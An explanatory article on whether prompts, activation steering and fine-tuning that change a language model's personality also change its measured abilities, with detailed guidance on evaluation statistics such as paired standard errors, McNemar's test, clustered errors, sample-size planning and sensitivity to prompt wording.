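# Do character-trait interventions change what language models can do, and how would we know?

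## What is claimed, and what would count as a change in capability

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), using billions of numerical weights set during training. The same model can write warmly or curtly, and both developers and users adjust its manner. A *trait intervention* is any change meant to shift a model's manner or disposition. Since about 2023, researchers have reported that these interventions also change scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Scores rose in some experiments and fell in others, by anything from a tenth of a point to tens of points. OpenAI, by contrast, describes ChatGPT's warmth and tone settings as a way to "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe" on its help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*.

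Suppose a model answers 80.0% of 1,000 test questions correctly, then scores 81.5% on the same questions after "Be careful" is added to the prompt. The second run has 15 more correct answers, but the model may have gained 15 and lost none, or gained 90 and lost 75. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is about 1.3 percentage points (pp) for a single score, so a rise of 1.5 pp is weak evidence of a real change. Even if the rise is real, it could come from the idea of carefulness, the mere presence of two extra words, replies that are easier for the grading program to read, or better reasoning.

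Researchers can change a trait in three places, and the easiest is the prompt, the text the model receives. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a short instruction before each test question, asking the model to decide by either "empathy and personal values" or "objective logic and consistency". These are the Feeling and Thinking poles of the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire.

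Activation steering alters some of the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it processes a text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, looked for neurons that are more active on text high in a trait such as extraversion and neurons that are more active on text low in it, then boosted one group and suppressed the other.

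The third place to intervene is the model's weights, which can be changed by further training. Liu and colleagues also did this, using 12,159 pairs of answers, each with one Thinking answer and one Feeling answer. They trained one copy of each model to prefer the Thinking answers and another to prefer the Feeling answers. The trained copies need no instruction afterwards because the models themselves have changed, whereas removing a prompt or stopping the steering restores the original model.

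Whichever the method, the comparison is with a *baseline*: the same model on the same questions without the intervention.

### From a question to a score

GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The tester puts each question into a template, a fixed frame of wording that may add worked examples or an instruction such as "reply with a number only". The model then generates a reply. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software either takes the most probable one or draws one at random according to those probabilities. A second program, the extractor, searches the reply for the final answer. A grader compares that answer with the reference and records a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't. The score is the average of these values.

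A model's manner can affect almost every step of this process. Liu and colleagues used two extraction rules for GSM8K in different parts of their work. One counted a reply as correct if any number in it matched the reference answer, and the other only if the last number did. A reply that correctly answers 18 dollars, then kindly adds that the next 7 days should go just as well, passes under the first rule and fails under the second. A wrong reply that mentions 18 before ending on a different number also passes under the first rule and fails under the second, but here the second rule is right. Their Feeling-trained copy of Llama 3.2 3B (Meta's small open model, with three billion weights) scores 78.38% on GSM8K in one of the paper's tables and 13.08% in another. The paper does not explain the gap, but the change of rule is the most likely cause.

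Some scoring faults do little harm to a comparison. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the extractor recognised only the labels A to D, but 87 of the 2,000 reference answers had other labels. That would cap every score at 95.65%. The cap is the same with and without the trait, so it mostly cancels when the scores are compared. A fault that depends on how the model writes does not cancel, because the trait changes how the model writes.

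The test setup affects scores much more than most traits do. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, has a GSM8K baseline of 15.54% in Liu and colleagues' work and 81.58% in Chen and colleagues'. Both teams tested the same released model on nearly the same problems, without any trait intervention, yet the scores differ by 66 percentage points. That gap is not evidence that one team's model could do arithmetic and the other's could not.

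### Capability as distinct from one score

A model's *capability* is what it can get right under good conditions, while its score measures what it got right in one setup. This is an old distinction in linguistics and psychology, where Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate it for machines without relying on a human notion of knowledge. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close the behaviour comes to that standard in an experiment. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a related definition, on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". "Tried" is an awkward word for a program, but it helps separate what a model can do from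 what it does. For example, a model playing a clown may give a silly answer to a sum it could do.

Millière and Rathkopf describe ways in which performance can fall short of competence, and a trait could plausibly work through several of them. One is that a task can demand more than the ability being tested. Models often do worse when asked to choose between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" by replying 1 or 2 than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to the two sentences. The models have the grammatical knowledge, but the form of the question interferes with their use of it. Another is limited computation. Many problems need more sequential steps than a model can carry out before its first token, so it does much better on them if it writes out its working. A trait that makes a model terse could cut that working short.

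A model can also answer a question correctly without having the ability being tested, because it has memorised the answer or guessed well. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The eight unsteered models that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 22.77% and 31.47% on it, and the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, beat the 7B version. Steering can raise or lower such scores, but these models had hardly any ability on GPQA for it to reduce.

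As worded, OpenAI's promise is about capability, so it could be true even if a chatbot set to "more warmth" gets more questions wrong in everyday use.

### Four claims of rising strength

Back to the model that went from 80.0% to 81.5%. Four different claims could follow from the experiment, each asking for more evidence than the one before:

1. The score rose in this test.
2. Carefulness caused the rise, and some other change to the prompt would not have.
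3. The model can now do things it could not do before.
4. Other models, and other kinds of task, respond the same way.

A baseline and a difference too large to be due to chance are enough to show that the score rose. Showing that the trait caused the rise also requires a *matched control*, which is a change of the same kind and size without the trait. For a prompt, the control is a neutral sentence of equal length. For steering, it is a random direction of equal strength, and for training, it is the same amount of further training on unaltered data.

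A change in a model's score after a character-trait intervention may not be due to the trait, because models also react to changes that have nothing to do with character. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put sentences expressing a user's happiness, anger or fear before GSM8K problems. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.00% at baseline and between 94.62% and 95.12% across six emotions. With paraphrased versions of the prompts, it scored between 87.18% and 93.32%. Someone who had tested only the paraphrased versions might have attributed the drop to emotion.

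When a study has no matched control, the opposite trait is a useful substitute. If carefulness itself improves performance, carelessness should not improve it just as much. Chen and colleagues steered four models of 7B to 9B parameters (from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families) toward high and low levels of each "Big Five" personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). All ten settings raised average accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions about things like length and format, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points. All ten lowered average accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 points.

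Because Chen and colleagues gave the steered and unsteered models identical inputs, any difference can be attributed to the steering. They argue that it must come from the persona, but steering also disturbs a large number of neurons, which could itself change performance. That disturbance is the obvious candidate explanation when high and low extraversion both improve obedience and both damage reasoning. Some of the effect may still come from the trait, because high openness beat low openness by 11.17 percentage points on average. But the low settings may disturb the network more, and only a run that steers randomly chosen neurons equally hard could settle that.

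Prompts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the Thinking and Feeling instructions each lowered ARC-Easy accuracy on all three models tested with prompts. Llama 3.2 3B lost 3.70 percentage points with the Thinking instruction and 5.65 with the Feeling instruction, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.85 and 1.35. Logic and empathy are unlikely to both impair performance on school science questions, so the drops might come from adding any extra instruction.

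A claim about the ability itself needs testing in more than one setup. At least one should be generous, with room for written working, a few examples, a forgiving answer extractor, and perhaps several attempts. If the baseline model matches the "careful" one when given space to work, the instruction only brought out an ability that was already present. That can be useful, but it is a finding about elicitation, or how to get a model to use the abilities it has. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question how to distinguish a model that lacks a capability from one that has it but fails to apply it, so we shouldn't expect a single clean test.

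Claims also differ in how many models they cover. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports an experiment in steering models toward different reasoning personas in successive paragraphs of their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.1% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from 62.3% to 64.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and from 44.4% to 48.8% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron. For Phi-4-reasoning it fell from 53.0% to 38.5%, a drop larger than the other three gains combined. If the experiment had included only the first three models, the improvement would have seemed to hold for models in general.

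Whether a gain carries over to other tasks is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the test measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) discusses this as construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. This is hardest to show for abstractions like "reasoning". A gain on IFEval is a gain in following instructions about format, and it would be odd to call that a gain in intelligence.

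*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a 2026 draft by the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Three readings of a lower score

When a score falls after a trait intervention, the model may have lost the ability, kept the ability but not used it, or answered correctly and been marked wrong. Each calls for a different remedy, so anyone choosing a model's character should care which one happened.

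Losing the ability is the serious case. If a company trains a model to be gentle and the model can no longer work out a drug dose, no prompt will restore the skill, and the company has to retrain the model or give up the trait. A prompt cannot cause this loss because it does not change the weights.

A score can fall without any loss of ability, though. In July 2023 many people took a paper comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as proof that it had got worse. One of the tests asked whether 500 numbers were prime, and all 500 were. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, added 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither could do the task and only the default guess had changed.

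Something similar may explain the largest drop that training caused in Liu and colleagues' basic tests. Their Thinking-trained Llama 3.2 3B fell from 73.50% to 71.25% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, while 22 of the 24 changes they measured were smaller than 1.2 percentage points. On another task, the same model chose the label "false" 92.86% of the time, up from 84.24% before training. A model that leans toward "no" will score lower on BoolQ, where most of the correct answers are "yes", even if it understands the passages as well as before.

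If the model has the ability but isn't using it, the problem is easier to fix. Someone can ask for written working, allow longer replies, or drop the trait for the tasks that suffer, but they have to think of doing so. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that changed behaviour and lost capability can seem much the same to users, because their old prompts stop working either way. A person who picks a breezy character for a homework helper will get the breezy model's answers, even if it could do better with a different prompt.

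An answer that an automatic test misreads is no less useful to a human reader. In the same GPT-4 comparison, the June version's programs scored worse because it had begun to put ordinary text around the code, and the test checked only whether the whole reply would run. The GSM8K results of Liu and colleagues probably include a larger effect of this kind. The Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B rose from 13.08% to 52.77% with the Feeling instruction added, and to 55.62% with the Thinking instruction. The two traits are opposites, yet both instructions raised the score by about 40 percentage points. Both also included a sentence requiring the model to follow the output format exactly, and that sentence is a more likely explanation for the gain than either trait.

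When software reads a model's output, however, following the requested format is part of the task. Liu and colleagues checked how often Llama 3.1 8B gave a one-word label when told to, using 1,009 items. The original model did so 580 times, the Thinking-trained copy 819 times and the Feeling-trained copy 77 times. The Feeling-trained copy's other 932 replies gave a label and then explained it. A person might welcome the explanation, but a program expecting one word would have rejected all 932 replies.

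## How far a score moves by chance: questions and sampled answers

The model whose score rose from 80.0% to 81.5% after someone added "Be careful" answered 1,000 questions. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. So would a second run on the same questions, because the software draws tokens at random. Either source of chance can move a score by a percentage point or more, and a short calculation gives the typical size of each effect.

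*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out that calculation for language models. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a very large pool of similar questions. A claim that carefulness helps with arithmetic is about the whole pool, not just the 1,000 sums in the test.

### The standard error of one score

Let p be the chance that the model correctly answers a question drawn at random from the pool. One answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1−p, so the average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from p. That distance is 1−p for a right answer and p for a wrong one, so the variance is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

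Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance np(1−p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The variance of accuracy is therefore p(1−p)/n, and the standard error is its square root, √(p(1−p)/n).

At 80% accuracy, p(1−p) is 0.16. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of such intervals contain the accuracy on the whole pool.

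| Questions | Standard error at 80% accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 pp | 68.9% to 91.1% | 7.1 pp |
| 500 | 1.8 pp | 76.5% to 83.5% | 2.2 pp |
| 5,000 | 0.6 pp | 78.9% to 81.1% | 0.7 pp |

Using a hundred times as many questions makes the standard error only ten times smaller. Many reported trait effects are 1 or 2 percentage points, about one standard error on a 500-question test.

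Each score in a comparison has its own error. If the baseline and the "careful" model had each answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the two variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 pp, which is more than the 1.5 pp the "careful" model gained.

### Question noise and answer noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of chance. Give each question its own success rate, the share of right answers the model would produce if it answered that question over and over. The law of total variance then says:

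total variance = variance of the success rates across questions + average variance of the answers to one question

The first part is question noise and the second is answer noise (Wang calls them data noise and prediction noise). For a question with success rate r, the answers have variance r(1−r). When answers are scored as right or wrong, the two parts always add up to p(1−p), so the standard error formula already covers both.

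Two models that each score 80% can have the same standard error for different reasons. One might always get the same 80% of the questions right and fail the rest. Its score would be the same on every rerun but would change with a different set of questions, so all its noise would be question noise. The other might have an 80% chance of getting each question right, so all its noise would be answer noise.

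Real models fall in between. Suppose a model always solves 70% of the questions, never solves 10%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. Its accuracy is 80%, with a question variance of 0.11 and an answer variance of 0.05. If it answers each of 500 questions K times and the tester averages the results, the variance of the score is (0.11 + 0.05/K)/500. The standard error is 1.79 pp with one answer per question and 1.55 pp with five. It would still be 1.48 pp with a million, because repeating the questions reduces only the answer variance.

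The standard error is easy to underestimate. Treating five answers to each of 500 questions as 2,500 independent results gives a standard error of 0.80 pp, about half the true one. Calculating it from the spread between five runs of the test gives about 0.45 pp for the average score, because every run uses the same questions and the spread therefore includes no question noise. That smaller figure is fine if only those particular questions matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public, but it is too small for a claim about arithmetic in general.

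Miller advises against another shortcut, setting the temperature to zero, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle every rerun gives the same answers. If a model's success rates on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero turns a 60% success rate into certain success and a 40% rate into certain failure. This removes the answer noise but triples the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance stays at 1/4. The score itself can also change. If the success rates are spread evenly from one third to 1, average accuracy rises from 66.7% to 75%.

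Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, are consistent with this. Most of the noise came from the choice of questions at temperature 0.2 and from the sampling of answers at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same.

When a model replies with a single letter, Miller recommends removing answer noise by recording the probability the model assigns to the correct letter, rather than sampling a letter and grading it. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing first, but sampling several answers to each question reduces the noise in that case. Neither method addresses variation from rewording a prompt or repeating a training run.

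### The same questions in both conditions

Trait experiments nearly always ask the model the same questions with and without the intervention, so a paired comparison can take the difference in score on each question. The difference is +1 if the model is right only with the intervention, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is the change in accuracy, and their variance gives the standard error of that change.

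If d is the share of discordant questions and δ is the change in accuracy, the average squared difference per question is d, because each discordant question contributes 1 and the rest contribute 0. The variance is therefore d − δ², and the standard error of the change over n questions is √((d − δ²)/n). When the change is small, this is approximately √(d/n).

This shows whether the 1.5 pp rise in the "Be careful" example could easily be chance, which the two accuracies alone cannot show. If the model gained 15 questions and lost none, 1.5% of the questions are discordant and the standard error is 0.38 pp. The rise is then almost four standard errors, which is strong evidence. If the model gained 90 and lost 75, the standard error is 1.28 pp and the rise could easily be chance. Both cases give the same accuracies, so a study should publish how many questions the model gained and how many it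 lost.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses those counts. If the intervention makes no difference on average, each discordant question is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Under that assumption, the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.006% for 15 gains and no losses, and about 28% for 90 gains and 75 losses. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

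The test uses only the questions that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 questions, in which a new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. The p-value for those 9 changes is 20/512, or 3.9%.

A model's answers can change between runs even without an intervention. If the model with even chances on 20% of the questions takes the test twice, it will give one right and one wrong answer to half of those questions, so 10% of all questions will be discordant. On a 1,000-question test, the standard error of the change in score is 1.0 pp. About one rerun in seven would differ from the first run by 1.5 pp or more, which is the size of the supposed benefit of carefulness. Running the baseline twice is an easy way to measure this variation before crediting a trait with a change in score.

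Using the same seed in both conditions does little to reduce the noise from sampling. Wang calls fixed seeds "brittle" because they work only when the model is exactly the same, and a trait intervention changes the probabilities that the random numbers are used to sample from.

If the model has answered each question several times, the tester should average its scores on each question before taking the difference between conditions. The standard error comes from how these differences vary across questions. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of persona prompts for writing data-analysis code, applies the same principle to 304 queries. Each query appeared in many conditions, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals by redrawing the queries at random 4,000 times, keeping each query's results together. Redrawing individual results would have made the intervals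 too narrow.

### How noisy real comparisons are

Wang calculated paired standard errors for all pairs of models across many tests, using millions of graded answers. For two models with similar accuracy p, the variance of the difference was close to p(1−p). If the scores were independent, it would be 2p(1−p), so pairing removes about half the variance. The standard error of a paired difference is therefore about the same as that of a single score, a rule readers can apply to a published table without seeing individual answers.

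Independent results in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) agree with this. The paper compared each pair of five open models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four common tests, for a total of 40 comparisons. In the median comparison, an unpaired analysis needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

Wang also found that answer noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons, because models tend to do badly on the same questions and most of the question noise cancels. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems that the models answered about 1,000 times each, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. The gap is larger for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks, in Wang's companion table, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026). The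 paired standard error there is 1.9 pp, while question noise alone would give 0.22 pp.

Sampling more answers per task therefore makes small effects easier to detect. With ten answers per task in each condition, the standard error on SWE-bench Verified would fall from 1.9 to about 0.64 percentage points. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs that started from the same model looked indistinguishable on this test in an unpaired analysis. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with pairing and 3.5 after averaging over five successive versions of each model. A study of a trait intervention also compares closely related models, so it should benefit in much the same way, unless the trait helps on some questions and hurts on others.

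The rule of thumb does not hold for models that score near random guessing on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Their errors are closer to those of two unrelated sets of answers. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not apply to graded essays or ratings of helpfulness.

Averaging also changes what the experiment measures. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers, the difference will be statistically significant, although few users would notice it. Wang points out that both models would score 100% if they answered each question many times and gave the majority answer. A trait that makes a model more consistent could therefore raise its average score without changing which questions it can get right.

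The model with the higher average can even be the less capable one. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Their averages are 10% and 50%. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct solutions, the first model will solve every problem with enough attempts, while the second will still solve only half. For a claim about capability, the success rates on individual questions are more informative than their average.

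### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that questions are independent, but in many tests they aren't. A reading test may have fifteen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Those fifteen questions therefore carry less information than fifteen questions about separate passages.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. It adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error to account for questions that share a passage. For each pair of such questions, the method multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. The added term is the sum of these products, counting each pair in both orders, divided by the square of the total number of questions. If a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, the products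 are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If every question about a passage has the same result, each passage counts as one question.

The correction can be large. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, it rose by only 10%.

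Scores vary even more by chance when many of the questions are versions of the same problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model for mathematics, on GSM-Symbolic, which makes templates from GSM8K problems and fills them with new names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the model's score varied by 2.7 pp from one draw of problems to the next. When they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each, it varied by 9.2 pp. With only 10 templates, the usual 95% confidence interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

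Grouping multiplies the variance by what survey statisticians call the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for groups of ten. A hundred such problems therefore give about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

Clustered methods need a fair number of groups. With 10 templates, Qiu's 95% intervals from redrawing whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. With 40 software tasks from a single repository, they never contained it, because one repository provides no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results on other problems and widens the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage for average accuracy back to between 93% and 98%.

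In a paired comparison, the same correction applies to the differences. Hard passages matter less here because they are hard in both conditions, but an intervention may affect a whole group of questions at once. Kotawala gives an example from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. Two neighbouring models on its leaderboard were 6.6 pp apart. Detecting that gap reliably would take 432 questions if the questions were independent. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and the correction raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 in the test. A trait that lowers scores only in law or only in physics would cause the same problem.

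Researchers testing several traits can analyze all the conditions together with a mixed model, which estimates the effect of each condition while allowing for the difficulty of every question and group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that Miller's paired method is a special case of this model with two conditions, and that the clustered version is too if questions within a group are equally correlated. Leaving individual questions out of the model can inflate the standard error. In the paper's comparison of six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, the first version of the mixed model mistakenly allowed for subjects but not individual questions, and the standard error of a difference was 1.57 pp. Adding the individual questions reduced it to 1.30 pp, close to the 1.28 pp from an ordinary paired test. Comparing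 many conditions also requires a correction for the number of tests.

### How many questions an effect needs

Researchers planning an experiment can use the standard error to calculate how many questions they need to detect an effect of a given size. The convention is a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

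For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference scatters around the true one, and 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. So the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Putting in the paired standard error √(d/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 7.84 × d/δ²

If 10% of the questions are discordant, a paired comparison needs 7.84 × 0.10/0.02², or about 1,960, questions to detect a change of 2 pp. An unpaired comparison at 80% accuracy has a variance of 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 instead of 0.10, so it needs about 6,300 questions in each condition. Halving the change to 1 pp quadruples the paired figure to about 7,840.

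The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect of an existing test, which is 2.80 × √(d/n). The middle row of the table uses GSM8K, whose standard test set has 1,319 problems.

| Questions | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 pp | 4.0 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 1,319 | 1.7 pp | 2.4 pp | 3.4 pp |
| 5,000 | 0.9 pp | 1.3 pp | 1.8 pp |

A test can still pick up a smaller effect, but it will miss it more than 20% of the time.

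The discordant share matters as much as the number of questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) tested changes to video question-answering systems and found discordant shares of only 2.5% to 7.5% for one kind of change. With the same number of questions, a 3.0 pp gain from that change was better evidence than a 3.5 pp gain from another kind that altered more answers. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) makes the same point about clinical trials, where power depends on how unevenly the discordant cases split.

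If a model's score rises by 2 pp and 10% of the questions are discordant, 6% change from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, a split of 3 to 2. If only 4% are discordant, 3% change from wrong to right and 1% from right to wrong, a split of 3 to 1. In that case 784 questions are enough to detect the gain, and about 31 of them would be discordant. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, used an exact calculation and got almost the same number, about 30 discordant pairs to detect a 3-to-1 split.

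Researchers can estimate the discordant share from a small pilot. Wang's rule gives an estimate of about 16% for two different models at 80% accuracy, and a mild change to one model's prompt should usually produce a smaller share. If the model's answers are sampled, running the baseline twice gives a rough lower limit for the share.

More answers per question can partly make up for a shortage of questions. Suppose answer noise accounts for 0.08 of the 0.10 variance and question noise for the other 0.02. With ten answers per question in each condition, the variance falls to 0.028, and detecting a change of 2 pp takes about 550 questions instead of 1,960. But the model then has to generate 5,500 answers per condition instead of 1,960, so new questions are a better use of computing time if the tester can find them.

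Standard sample-size calculators can mislead here. Kotawala tried five of them on a comparison between accuracies of 65% and 60% with moderately correlated answers, which requires a sample size of 1,028. People sometimes multiply a calculator's unpaired figure by one minus the correlation. With three of the five calculators, this gives 515, about half the required size.

Kotawala's 40 comparisons show roughly how small a gap common tests can detect. Seven of the gaps were 2 percentage points or less, and in all seven cases the test had too few questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. The tests had enough questions for all 23 gaps above 5 points and for some of the 10 in between. These comparisons were between different models, so the same tests should detect somewhat smaller gaps when a trait intervention changes few answers.

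The ARC-Easy results from the experiment with Thinking and Feeling instructions are based on 2,000 questions. If 10% of them were discordant, the standard error of a change would be 0.7 pp. Qwen2.5 7B's drops of 0.85 and 1.35 pp would then be 1.2 and 1.9 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. Llama 3.2 3B's drops of 3.70 and 5.65 pp are hard to attribute to chance, since even with 30% discordant questions, the smaller one would be three standard errors.

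### Tests with few questions

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve. The average of many independent scores closely follows that curve, by the central limit theorem, but the fit can be poor with few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies and checked how often the usual intervals contained the true accuracy. The 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular alternative that redraws the questions at random, also contained it too rarely.

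A shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is tolerable for many purposes. The problem is worse when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, its calculated standard error is zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. If a model answers 48 out of 50 correctly, its interval runs from 90.6% to 101.4%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for the normal interval around a single score. The first, the Wilson interval, contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, calculating the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed score. For 48 out of 50 it runs from 86.5% to 98.9%, and for 20 out of 20 from 83.9% to 100%. The second is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the results. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.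 Both take one line of code in standard software and also work on large tests, so there is little reason to keep the normal interval for a single score.

For paired comparisons, the normal approximation is safe only if enough questions are discordant. A 1,000-question test with 9 discordant questions has too few. With 8 fixes and 1 break, the approximation gives a p-value of 2.0%, about half the exact 3.9%. The choice of method can also matter on large tests if the result is borderline. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test with 10,042 questions, Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 pp between Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The p-value was 4.9% by the approximation and 5.4% by the exact test, so the gap was significant at the 5% level only by the approximation.

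The exact test is slightly too cautious. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, its power was 76%, against 79% for the approximate version. For small paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis that accounts for the correlation between the two sets of answers, because the non-Bayesian intervals they tried missed the true difference too often. They consider a simpler Bayesian analysis that ignores the pairing a reasonable alternative, though its intervals can be wider.

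Some tests are too small for any method to detect a change. If 10% of 50 questions are discordant, there are only five. Even the most uneven split, with all five gained and none lost, would not be significant at the 5% level, because five fair coins all land the same way 2 times in 32, or 6.25% of the time.

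## Variation from wording, software, training seeds and graders

The error bars in the previous section cover the choice of questions and the randomness of sampled answers. The prompt template, computer setup, trained copy of the model and grader all stay fixed. Another reasonable template or grader would give a different score, and asking more questions does not remove that difference.

### Wording

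Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of prompts: capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a label such as "Passage" and its text. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, mostly with Llama 2 and Falcon models. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. These gaps overstate the typical effect because they compare extremes. Ten draws from a bell curve span about three standard deviations, so a 7.5-point gap means a format typically moves the score by about 2.4 points.

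Format could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in another format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant by McNemar's test on 1,000 questions. The test was valid each time, but its results apply only to new questions in the same format.

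Those models are old, but *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the prompts in ways that leave the correct answer the same. When each word had a 50% chance of a typo, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 4.28 pp on average and that of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, fell by 9.32. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.61 pp but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.87. Clean paraphrases written by GPT-4o changed most models' scores by about 1 pp or less, though GPT-5's fell by around 5.

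Some of these losses have little to do with reasoning. In a programming test, models given prompts with randomly split words copied the splits into their code, producing lines like "return numbe r", which cannot run.

Romanou and colleagues split the variance as Wang did, but used rewordings instead of repeated answers. Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each version of a prompt was run only once, so they include any variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

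Rewording a prompt can shift scores across a whole test, or raise them on some questions and lower them on others. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports asking GPT-4o very hard science questions 100 times each, beginning with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". The success rate on single questions differed by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the test. Adding more questions helps to average out such opposing effects, but it doesn't reduce a shift that all questions share.

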